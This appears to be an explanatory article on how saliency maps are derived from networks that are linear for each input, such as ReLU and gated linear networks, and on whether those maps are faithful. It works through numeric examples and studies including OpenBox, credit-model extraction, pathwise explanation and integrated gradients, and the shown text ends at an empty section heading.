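# Saliency maps from networks that are linear for each input: how they are built and whether they can be trusted

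## What a saliency map is and how a network can be linear for one input

A saliency map is a picture or list that scores each feature of an input by its importance to one prediction of a model. When the model classifies images, the features are pixels, and the map is usually an image of the same size whose bright spots mark the high-scoring pixels. Any method that assigns such scores is called feature attribution, and the features can also be words or tabular data, according to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*. People use the scores when accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to rely on a model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction.

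Scores of this sort are easy to get for one family of neural networks. For any single input, these networks compute a weighted sum of its features, often plus a constant, and anyone who can inspect the network can recover the weights exactly. The weights change from input to input, so the network as a whole is not a linear model. Researchers disagree about what the weights explain but agree on the arithmetic, which can be shown in an example with two inputs.

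### From a linear model to a ReLU network

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The constant b is the bias term, the part of the output that no feature multiplies. Each weight is also the model's gradient for its feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. In a linear model, this rate is the same for every input.

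Many people treat linear models as the standard of readability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that their weights are fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The weight accurately describes how the model computes its output, but it is a poor guide to how vaccination relates to flu risk.

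A neural network stacks weighted sums in layers, with a nonlinear function between one layer and the next. Without that function, the network would be equivalent to a single linear model. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 elsewhere (Berzal, 2026, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*). A ReLU therefore acts as a gate that is open when its weighted sum is positive and shut otherwise, so the network's input determines which weights are active.

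Here is a network with two inputs and two gates:

f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2)

At the point (2, 1), the first unit receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the second receives 2 − 1 = 1. Both gates are open, so f = 2·2 − 3·1 = 1. Open gates leave their inputs unchanged, so we can remove the ReLUs and simplify the formula to −x1 + 5·x2 − 2. Its weights, (−1, 5), are called the effective weights at this input because they multiply the input when every gate is held at its value for that input. The bias term is −2.

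At (1, 2) the first unit again receives 2, but the second receives −1, so its gate is shut. The formula simplifies to 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which gives f = 4. The bias term is still −2, but the effective weights are now (2, 2). Because the weight on x1 has changed sign, increasing x1 slightly lowers the score near (2, 1) but raises it near (1, 2), even though the network's parameters are the same.

Two gates allow four combinations, and each one has its own linear formula:

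| Open gates | Where | f equals | Effective weights | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 5·x2 − 2 | (−1, 5) | −2 |
| first only | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | (2, 2) | −2 |
| second only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −3·x1 + 3·x2 | (−3, 3) | 0 |
| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each row describes a linear region, a set of inputs that share one gate pattern and so one linear function. A network whose input space is divided this way is piecewise linear. Inside a region, a small enough change to the input does not flip any gate, so the effective weights of a ReLU network equal its gradient. On a boundary such as x1 = x2, the slopes of the neighbouring formulas differ, and the gradient is defined only by convention.

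The same simplification works at any depth. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the gates of each layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every shut one. A layer's output is then D times its weighted sums, and substituting one layer into the next leaves a product of matrices. For two hidden layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, biases b1 and b2, and an output layer w3, b3, the result is:

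f(x) = w3·D2·W2·D1·W1·x + (w3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + w3·D2·b2 + b3)

The expression in front of x is the row of effective weights, and the expression in brackets is the bias term, which also depends on the gates, as the last column of the table shows. *B-cosification* (2024) describes the gradient of a piecewise-linear network as an exact summary of its computation except for this input-dependent bias. Leaving the bias out is an error when a network has one. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, build an effective weight matrix from the active neurons and set the output equal to weights times input, with no constant. In the two-gate network, omitting the bias gives 3 at the point (2, 1), where the true output is 1. The output is exactly W(x) times x, with a matrix W(x) that depends on the input, only when the bias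 term is zero. Networks with that property are called data-dependent linear, or dynamic linear.

The size of a region determines how far from an input its effective weights still apply. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes the region around an input as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. Sudjianto and colleagues drew a network with two inputs and six hidden units, two in the first layer and four in the second, and counted 22 regions. A theorem in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a lower bound on the maximum number of regions a network can have, and this bound grows exponentially with depth. For two inputs and five hidden layers of ten units each, the bound is 21,875,000, whereas the same fifty units in a single layer can make at most 1,276 regions.

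Real networks seem to stay far below that maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and its experiments suggest the same for trained networks. It also shows that, before training, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In a large network, the effective weights may therefore be exact only in a very small neighbourhood of the input. Sudjianto and colleagues found that networks with more parameters than necessary produce regions containing a single training example, which they consider a serious defect.

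### The first gradient saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture by comparing a deep network with a linear model. They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on the score for one class. If the score were linear, they reasoned, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network's score is not linear in the image, so they approximated it near the given image with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that matches the score's value and slope at that point. The weights of this function are the gradient. For a piecewise-linear network, the expansion is exact throughout the region around the image where the network is linear, and its weights are the effective weights.

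After the network processes the image, one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. At (2, 1) in the two-gate network, the map would be (1, 5), which hides the minus sign on x1.

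The score here is the logit, the class score before the network turns it into a probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability in a companion experiment, which generated an image to maximise a class's score, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in earlier work on Bayesian classification. They tested their own maps by using them to locate objects. A map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used the map's highest- and lowest-scoring pixels as samples of object and background colours, and a separate segmentation program then outlined the whole object by colour. They entered this system in a 2013 localisation contest without training it on object positions. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had such training.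 This is fair evidence that gradients tend to be large on or near the object, but it does not show whether the network used the object to classify the photograph.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Someone who asks why a score is so high usually wants each feature's contribution, which is its effective weight times its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments and a linear forecast of capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the weights, and x2's is almost ten times larger. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 contributes more, supplying $105,000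 of the final $115,000 while x2 supplies $10,000.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used the same point to criticize gradient maps in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same for every image, so it can hardly show what is salient in a particular one. A piecewise-linear network has the same problem within each region. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives contributions that do depend on the image. For example, the points (2, 1) and (10, 1) lie in the same region of the two-gate network and have the same gradient, (−1, 5). The contributions of x1 and x2 are −2 and 5 at the first point and −10 and 5 at the second, where x1 dominates and lowers the score to −7.

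A contribution is measured relative to a baseline, a reference input, which is zero dollars in the investment example. Attributions satisfy completeness if they add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. A map of contributions is usually called gradient times input. How to handle the bias term in such a map is a separate problem.

### Three senses of faithfulness

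A good explanation should be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take this to mean that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be in the worst position of all. Researchers have made "the reasoning behind the prediction" precise in different ways, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several that are not equivalent. Three senses of faithfulness matter for networks that are linear for each input.

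An explanation is faithful in the weakest sense if it reproduces the output. At (2, 1), the contributions −2 and 5 and the bias term −2 add up to 1, which is the value of f there. As Sarpong and Commey observe, any method with completeness passes this check trivially, so passing it is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

A more demanding sense requires the explanation to predict the effect of changes to the input. Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's response, and they measure its faithfulness by its prediction error. According to the contributions at (2, 1), setting x2 to zero should lower the score by 5, to −4, and f(2, 0) is indeed −4. Setting x1 to zero should remove a contribution of −2 and raise the score to 3. Instead, the score falls to f(0, 1) = 0 because the change shuts both gates.

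Scoring each feature by the effect of removing it instead gives 1 for x1 and 5 for x2. These scores are correct for each removal, but they add up to 6, while the output is 1. So which explanation of the prediction is better depends on which of the two senses is used. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises among three established measures of response to change, any two of which can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the changes that the scores imply and the changes that occur. Sufficiency is how far the model's score drops when only the top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is how far it drops when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a measure has to justify it by the explanation's claim and intended use.

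In the third sense, a faithful explanation shows which features the model relies on. At (1, 2) the effective weights are (2, 2), but the two features are not interchangeable, as the equal weights would suggest, because swapping their values lowers the score from 4 to 1. The network compares x1 with x2 through its second gate, which is shut at (1, 2), so the comparison does not show up in the weights there.

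Nobody can check what a real network relies on by reading a formula like this. The chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labels "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two attribution methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book, a third highlights only the book, and there is no ground truth for judging which is correct. Researchers can create a ground truth by using a protocol from Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey describe. They plant shortcut words in training text, verify that the trained model uses them, and then check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top.

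The dispute is about which of these senses exact linearity satisfies. The linear form reproduces the network's output by construction, provided the bias term is included. It also predicts the effect of a change to the input, as long as no gate flips. The algebra does not guarantee that large weights or contributions mark the features the model relies on.

Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, argue that the linear map already explains the prediction, and that saliency maps made from it can reassure practitioners that "the model is predicting well for the right reasons". A second camp, which began with *B-cos Networks* (2022) and includes *B-cos GNNs* (2026), accepts the linear map as an accurate summary but holds that people can read the weights only after training has aligned them with patterns in the input. Sceptics think saliency maps cannot justify this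 kind of trust. They can cite Lipton's caution that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, and Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

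## The view that the network's own linear map explains its prediction

Many methods explain a neural network by replacing it with a simpler model. LIME, a widely used example, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a linear model to the results. The fitted model only approximates the network, sometimes badly. Some researchers consider it unnecessary when the network already computes a weighted sum for each input, because those weights are part of the network's own calculation. *SpecXAI* (Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument using two well-known image classifiers that are linear around any given image. LIME's explanations differed markedly from maps based on the networks' own linear operators, mostly by giving the background too much importance.

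Veness and colleagues built a network in which this weighted sum is especially easy to recover. Their main aim was fast learning from a single pass through the data, and they present the saliency maps as a further benefit.

### How a gated linear network makes a prediction

A gated linear network estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether an image shows a 3. Every neuron predicts the answer by combining the probabilities it receives from the layer below, whereas in an ordinary network the hidden neurons compute intermediate features and only the last layer predicts the answer.

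The rule for combining them is geometric mixing. The neuron converts each incoming probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), takes a weighted sum and converts the result back to a probability with the sigmoid function σ, which is the inverse of the logit:

output = σ(w1·logit(p1) + w2·logit(p2) + … + wd·logit(pd))

Suppose two neurons forecast probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their logits are 2.20 and 0.41. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the weighted sum is 1.30, which corresponds to a combined probability of 0.79. A forecast with weight zero has no influence, and if all the weights are zero, the output is 1/2. A single forecast close to 0 can bring the result close to 0 if its weight is positive, which Veness and colleagues call a right of veto.

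With fixed weights, a stack of such neurons would be no more powerful than one neuron. Each neuron therefore stores several weight vectors, and a gate selects one of them for each input. The gate depends on the original input features z, not on the previous layer's output. The simplest gate checks which side of a flat boundary the input lies on, by testing whether v·z ≥ b for some direction v and offset b. Each side is called a half-space. A neuron with four such boundaries can distinguish 16 combinations of sides and stores a weight vector for each. The number of boundaries per neuron is its context dimension.

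Veness and colleagues draw the boundaries at random before training and never adjust them. Inputs that point in similar directions tend to fall on the same sides, so the network treats them with similar weights. All the learning takes place in the weights, and it is local. Each neuron has its own loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct answer. After each training example, the algorithm changes the neuron's active weights by

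−η·(p − y)·logit(inputs)

where η is the learning rate, p is the neuron's output and y is 1 or 0 according to the correct answer. It then clips any weight that has left a fixed range. The neuron needs no error signal from the layers above it, so there is no backpropagation. For given inputs, the loss is also a convex function of the active weights, which means that gradient descent on them cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

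### From many layers to one weight vector

Each neuron finishes by applying the sigmoid, and the next layer starts by applying the logit. The two operations cancel, so only the weighted sums remain between the input and the final sigmoid:

probability = σ(W_L(z) · … · W_2(z) · W_1(z) · logit(p0))

Here p0 is the input after the network squashes each feature into the range from ε to 1 − ε, for some small ε, so that it can serve as a probability. Each row of the matrix W_i(z) is the weight vector selected by the gate of one neuron in layer i. W_1(z) has one column per input feature, and W_L(z) has a single row because the last layer has one neuron. The product of all the matrices is therefore a single row with one weight per feature. These are the network's effective weights for that input.

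A network with two inputs, two neurons in the first layer and one in the second shows the collapse. Suppose that the gates select the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) in the first layer and (0.6, 0.2) in the second. The effective weights are then

0.6·(0.5, 0.5) + 0.2·(1, −1) = (0.5, 0.1)

If the squashed inputs are 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted sum of their logits is 0.5·2.20 + 0.1·0.41 = 1.14, and the predicted probability is 0.76. Computing the prediction layer by layer gives the same number. The first-layer neurons output 0.79 and 0.86, and mixing these with weights 0.6 and 0.2 gives 0.76.

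When the input is an image, the effective weights have the same shape, so they can be displayed directly as a saliency map. Veness and colleagues conclude that gated linear networks don't need gradient-based methods such as that of Simonyan and colleagues, and that the maps require no further computation. However, the matrices still have to be multiplied. For a network with layers of 50, 25 and 1 neurons and 784 pixels, that takes about 40,000 multiplications, roughly as many as a second prediction. This is a small amount of computation, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the backward pass that produces a gradient map.

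### The maps of handwritten digits

Veness and colleagues made their maps from a classifier of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier consisted of ten gated linear networks, each separating one digit from the others. Every network had layers of 50, 25 and 1 neurons and a context dimension of 4. They trained the networks in one pass through the data, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Each neuron also receives a constant input with its own learned weight, and they left these bias weights out of the maps.

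They base their claim about "the right reasons" on the appearance of these maps, which preserve the characteristic shape of each digit. They did not measure how well the maps predict the networks' behaviour, and they give no accuracy for these networks. The 98% accuracy on MNIST that they report elsewhere is for a larger classifier with 128 neurons per layer.

The digit shapes in the maps must come from training, because all the weights within a layer start out equal and the untrained map is a uniform grey. This counts in favour of the maps. But under the learning rule, each update to a first-layer neuron adds a multiple of the current training image, in logit form, to its weights. Apart from the effect of clipping, both the weights of that layer and the effective weights are therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of training images. They would probably resemble digits whether or not the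 network classified the image correctly, and the resemblance does not show which strokes determined the prediction.

By the same mechanism, a stray mark in every training image of a 3 could leave a trace in the weights, so a map might well reveal that the network was wrongly relying on the mark. Veness and colleagues did not add such a mark to test this. MNIST is unlikely to provide many examples, because its images show digits on blank backgrounds, with few other clues for a network to use.

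### Where the formula departs from the network

One limit on reading the collapsed formula's weights as an explanation is that the formula is linear in the logits of the squashed inputs, not in the pixels. If the network scales brightness evenly into the range from 0.01 to 0.99, a black pixel has a logit of −4.6, a white one 4.6 and a medium grey one 0. A black background pixel then contributes as much as a white pixel with the same weight, but in the opposite direction. Only medium grey pixels contribute nothing whatever their weights.

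The constant inputs add a bias term. The formula can include them as an extra feature that every layer passes on, but this feature has no location in the image, and the published maps omit it. How much a map loses by this varies between networks. Druc and colleagues trained a ReLU network to reproduce pictures of rotated squares, once without bias terms and once with them. In the second network, the bias terms produced most of the square, and the part that depended on the effective weights only corrected its edges. This shows that a bias term can produce most of a network's output, but it does not show that the digit maps omit much, because the network was of a different kind and had a different task.

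The formula also omits clipping, which the algorithm uses to keep every neuron's output between ε and 1 − ε. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and a hidden neuron has a weighted sum of 6. Its sigmoid is 0.998, which the algorithm cuts to 0.99, so the next layer receives a logit of 4.6, while the formula still passes on 6. While the neuron is clipped, small changes to its inputs have no effect on its output, but the formula gives them full weight. Training pushes every neuron towards 0 or 1, so this may happen often on easy images. An exact map would have to treat the clip as another gate.

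The last limit is that a gated linear network's output can jump at the boundary between two regions, and the effective weights on either side do not show the jump. It can happen because a gate switches between two weight vectors that need not give the same output anywhere on the boundary. For example, if an input close to (0.9, 0.6) in the small gated linear network above lies just across a boundary of the second neuron, and the neuron's weights there are (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1), the effective weights change from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5). The probability then drops from 0.76 to 0.60 for practically the same input. In a ReLU network the output does not jump, because a gate flips exactly where the unit's weighted sum is zero. On the boundary x1 = x2 of the earlier two-gate ReLU network, for example, the formulas on both sides give 6 at the point (2, 2).

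With the bias and the clipping included, the weighted sum still reproduces the output exactly, so the basic claim holds. The digit maps do not test the two stricter senses of faithfulness.

### Exact linear models from ReLU networks

A year earlier, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) had argued for reading a network's own weights in piecewise-linear networks in general, not just those with this unusual design. Their method, OpenBox, passes each training example through the network and records which gates are open. For each new gate pattern, it multiplies out the weights. This produces a list of linear classifiers, each with the region where it applies. Together, they reproduce the network for every input in those regions.

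Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used two networks, each with only ten hidden units, one to distinguish ankle boots from bags and the other to distinguish coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per pair, OpenBox matched the networks' predictions exactly. LIME's local models were very wrong about coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities lay outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox also gave about half the images exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, while LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less alike. These results show the weakness of LIME more than the value of the weights, because OpenBox is constructed to match the network and to give one explanation per region.

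Whether people can understand the weights is a separate question, and the results were mixed. For boots and bags, the weights highlighted recognisable parts such as the heel and ankle, but logistic regression already classified 99.7% of these images correctly. Coats and pullovers are harder to tell apart. The network classified 86.8% of them correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, but Chu and colleagues concede that this gain came "at the cost of cluttered decision features". They then retrained the network with its weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. The new weights highlighted collars and shoulders, and accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7%. However, a single region of the retrained network contained more than 98% of the training images, so the network was close to one linear classifier.

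Chu and colleagues also tested the weights by setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measuring how much the constrained network's prediction changed. On average, the prediction changed more when they removed the pixels with the largest OpenBox weights than when they removed those with the largest LIME weights, and more images switched class. This result is relevant to whether the weights predict the effect of changing the input, but in these networks a single linear formula covered nearly all the training images.

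OpenBox can answer the objection that the weights of the two-gate ReLU network at (1, 2) do not show its comparison of x1 with x2, because it reports the boundaries of the region as well as the weights inside it. The gate that is shut at (1, 2) has the boundary condition x1 − x2 ≤ 0, whose coefficients (1, −1) show the comparison. A complete explanation then consists of one set of weights for the score and another for every boundary that matters. This is manageable with ten hidden units, but with thousands, users would need some way to choose among the boundaries that remain after OpenBox discards the redundant ones.

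### A bank's use of the extracted models

Sudjianto and colleagues, several of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, applied the same kind of extraction to credit decisions. Regulated lenders have to show that a model is conceptually sound, for instance that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default. They can check this in a linear model from the signs of the coefficients, and if a neural network is a set of linear models, they can do the same for each one.

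A network can use so many linear models that few training examples support each one. On a public credit dataset with about 7,900 training examples and 35 features, a network with four layers of 40 units used 7,423 different linear models, almost one per applicant. Of the regions where these models apply, 98.2% contained either a single training example or only examples with the same outcome. On a simpler dataset of points in two concentric circles, the network used 530 linear models for 1,600 training points, and the corresponding figure was 84.9%. Sudjianto and colleagues regard the coefficients in such small regions as unreliable and interpret only the local models whose regions have enough examples. This restriction considerably weakens the method's appeal, which is that it explains every prediction exactly. The weights give the exact calculation for each applicant, but the data provide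 little reason to think that they describe a stable relationship.

To fix this, they grouped neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fitted a new linear model to each group. On the public credit data, this left a single group, so one logistic regression could replace the whole network. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had a slightly higher AUC on test data than the network (0.805 against 0.800). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter.

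A case study on home loans gave a similar result. A network with 55 predictors and two layers of five units divided the borrowers into 62 regions. In the larger regions, a higher credit score lowered the risk of default and a larger loan relative to the value of the house raised it, as lenders would expect. Merging the regions into three raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The models for these three regions differed in sensible ways. For borrowers of low credit quality, the most important feature was whether they were already behind on their payments.

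This comes closer than the digit maps to checking a model's reasons, because the analysts compared the coefficients with expectations they held independently of the model. However, the three merged models are newly fitted, so they are no longer the network's own linear maps. They can justify replacing the network, but explaining the original network would still require referring to its 62 regions.

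Another route is to limit the number of regions during training. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a ReLU network trained on the circles data with a constraint that sets many weights to zero, which left just over ten non-trivial linear models. The paper rates the interpretability of such networks at four stars for single predictions and two and a half for the model as a whole. These ratings are the judgement of the people who proposed the constraint, not the result of a test with users.

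### Whether the weights or the gates carry the explanation

Gated linear networks have random gates and learn only their weights, but much of what a ReLU network learns may be in its gates. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) analyses a ReLU network by its paths. A path runs from one input feature through one unit in each layer to the output, and it is active if every gate along it is open. Without bias terms, each active path contributes its input value times the product of its weights, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions.

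In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they fixed a network's gates and trained only its weights. Accuracy was 67.1% with random gates and 79.7% with gates from a trained network. An ordinary network, which learned both gates and weights, reached 80.3%. Looking only at the weights may therefore miss much of what such a network has learned.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed the deep linearly gated network, in which one network computes the gates and a second applies them and holds the weights. The gating network contains no ReLUs, so the sum that controls each gate is a linear function of the image, with the same coefficients for every image. Each gate therefore divides the images along a flat boundary, much as the half-spaces of a gated linear network do, except that training determines where the boundary lies.

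The second network can work without receiving the image. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality*, replaced its input with a constant 1 while the gating network, which still had ReLUs in this test, received the photograph. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, reached 93.4% accuracy in this form and 93.6% in its ordinary form. Applying the layers' gates in a shuffled order made no significant difference either. With a constant input, the second network's weights multiply no pixels, so the photograph affects the prediction only through the gates.

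Removing the ReLUs from the gating network was more costly:

| Version of VGG-16 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear gating | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Linear gating with max-pooling | 92.1% | 69.1% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and is harder. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, recovers much of the loss but is itself nonlinear.

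Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that the linear gating network is "the only useful source of interpretability" in deep networks. If they are right, the linear map that Veness and colleagues examine would not help explain a prediction, at least in networks that learn their gates. But the experiments measured accuracy, not interpretability. They show that the classifier can work without any visible pattern in the second network's weights, but not that a person could understand a prediction from the gates, of which VGG-16 has thousands. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not explain any individual prediction from the gates.

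### Splitting the map into paths

Paths also allow a criticism of the map that leaves the network unchanged. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, accept that the full linear map is exact but argue that it mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. Their example is a network with two inputs that amounts to

y = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2) − 1

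where a positive y indicates the positive class. At the point (1, 4) all three gates are open, and the formula simplifies to y = −2·x1 + 5 = 3. The effective weight of x2 is zero, so a saliency map would leave x2 blank. Yet x2 acts on the output along two paths. On the first its weight is 1 and on the second it is −1, and the two cancel. The first path alone supports the positive class, with x2 contributing 4 and x1 contributing −1.

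The blank for x2 is correct for small changes, which leave y at 3, but misleading about large ones, because setting x2 to zero closes both inner gates and lowers y to 1. The first path alone does not predict this drop of 2 either.

Lim and colleagues therefore select only some of the active units. Their algorithm works backward from the output and keeps, up to a set number in each layer, the units that most raise the chosen class's score relative to the other classes. It then builds a linear map from the paths through those units. In a photograph of a fox, one map highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. In a photograph of a mantis that the network had mislabelled "prison", the map for that label highlighted a background that looked like bars.

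They compared the maps on VGG-16 with ten classes of photographs, using two scores. The insertion score is the network's average confidence as pixels are added in order of their supposed importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is its average confidence as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weights | 0.822 | 0.255 |
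| Contributions | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

Of the seven methods that Lim and colleagues tested, the effective weights had the lowest insertion score and the contributions the second lowest. Selected paths had the highest, though two other methods did slightly better on deletion. So the exact map, which omits only the bias term, ranked pixels less well than a map that discards part of the calculation. The comparison favours path selection to some extent, because the algorithm selects units that support the class and the scores measure how well a map identifies pixels that support it. A selected-path map can also be drawn for any class, right or wrong, and it leaves out most of the evidence against that class. Explaining why the network predicted "prison" rather than "mantis" would therefore require maps for both classes and some assurance that the discarded units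 did not decide the outcome.

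## Turning the linear map into a saliency map

Knowing the exact linear map for an input does not settle what the saliency map should show. For example, the two-gate ReLU network f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (2, 1). Its gradient there is (−1, 5). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions (−2, 5), which add up to 3 because they leave out the bias term of −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (−10/3, 13/3), which adds up to 1. All these scores follow exactly from the network's weights. They differ because the methods treat the bias term differently and because the gradient measures the effect of small changes around (2, 1), whereas integrated gradients divides up the change in output between (0, 0) and (2, 1).

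### Gradient times input and the missing bias term

Researchers originally multiplied the gradient by the input to make maps look sharper. Ancona and colleagues note that some of the extra sharpness may come from the image itself, since it is now a factor in the map. The better reason for multiplying is that the resulting contributions sum to the output minus the bias term.

That exception can matter a great deal. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, trained image classifiers and then let each part of the local linear formula choose the class alone:

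| Dataset | Whole formula | Contributions only | Bias term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

A map of contributions leaves out the bias term, which is a single number for each class and multiplies no pixel. The bias term depends on the gates and so varies from image to image, which is why it is enough on its own to classify 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

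Wang and colleagues therefore pass the bias term back through the layers and divide it among the input features, so that the shares add up to it exactly. The network does not determine how to divide it, so they offer three rules. One assigns a negative bias mainly to the inputs with the largest positive contributions, on the reasoning that the bias is there to offset them. Each rule produces a different map, and all three maps satisfy completeness, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

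### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They represent the absence of all features by a baseline input x′, for example a black image. Their method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along it and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

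IG_i(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

In a piecewise-linear network, the integral is the average of the effective weights in the regions the line crosses, weighted by the length of line in each. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) crosses two regions of the two-gate network. Over the first third of the line, only the second gate is open, and the effective weights are (−3, 3). Over the other two thirds, both gates are open, and the weights are (−1, 5). The average is (−5/3, 13/3), and multiplying it by (2, 1) entry by entry gives the scores −10/3 and 13/3.

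Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change in its value. Here the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. The attribution for x1 is 4/3 lower than its contribution, and the attribution for x2 is 2/3 lower. Together these differences account for the bias term of −2, which the method has divided between the features in the ratio of their values.

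Sundararajan and colleagues mainly wanted to solve another problem, saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients give x a score of 1.

The straight line is a choice, and other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. In the two-gate network, changing x1 first takes the output from 0 to −4, and changing x2 then takes it from −4 to 1. Changing x2 first has no effect, so x1 gets all the credit:

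| Scores at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, straight line | −10/3 | 13/3 | 1 |
| Path that changes x1 first | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Path that changes x2 first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even the sign of x1's score depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics also gives such features equal scores, by averaging over all the orders in which features can change, and here it gives (−1.5, 2.5). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

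### Networks without bias terms

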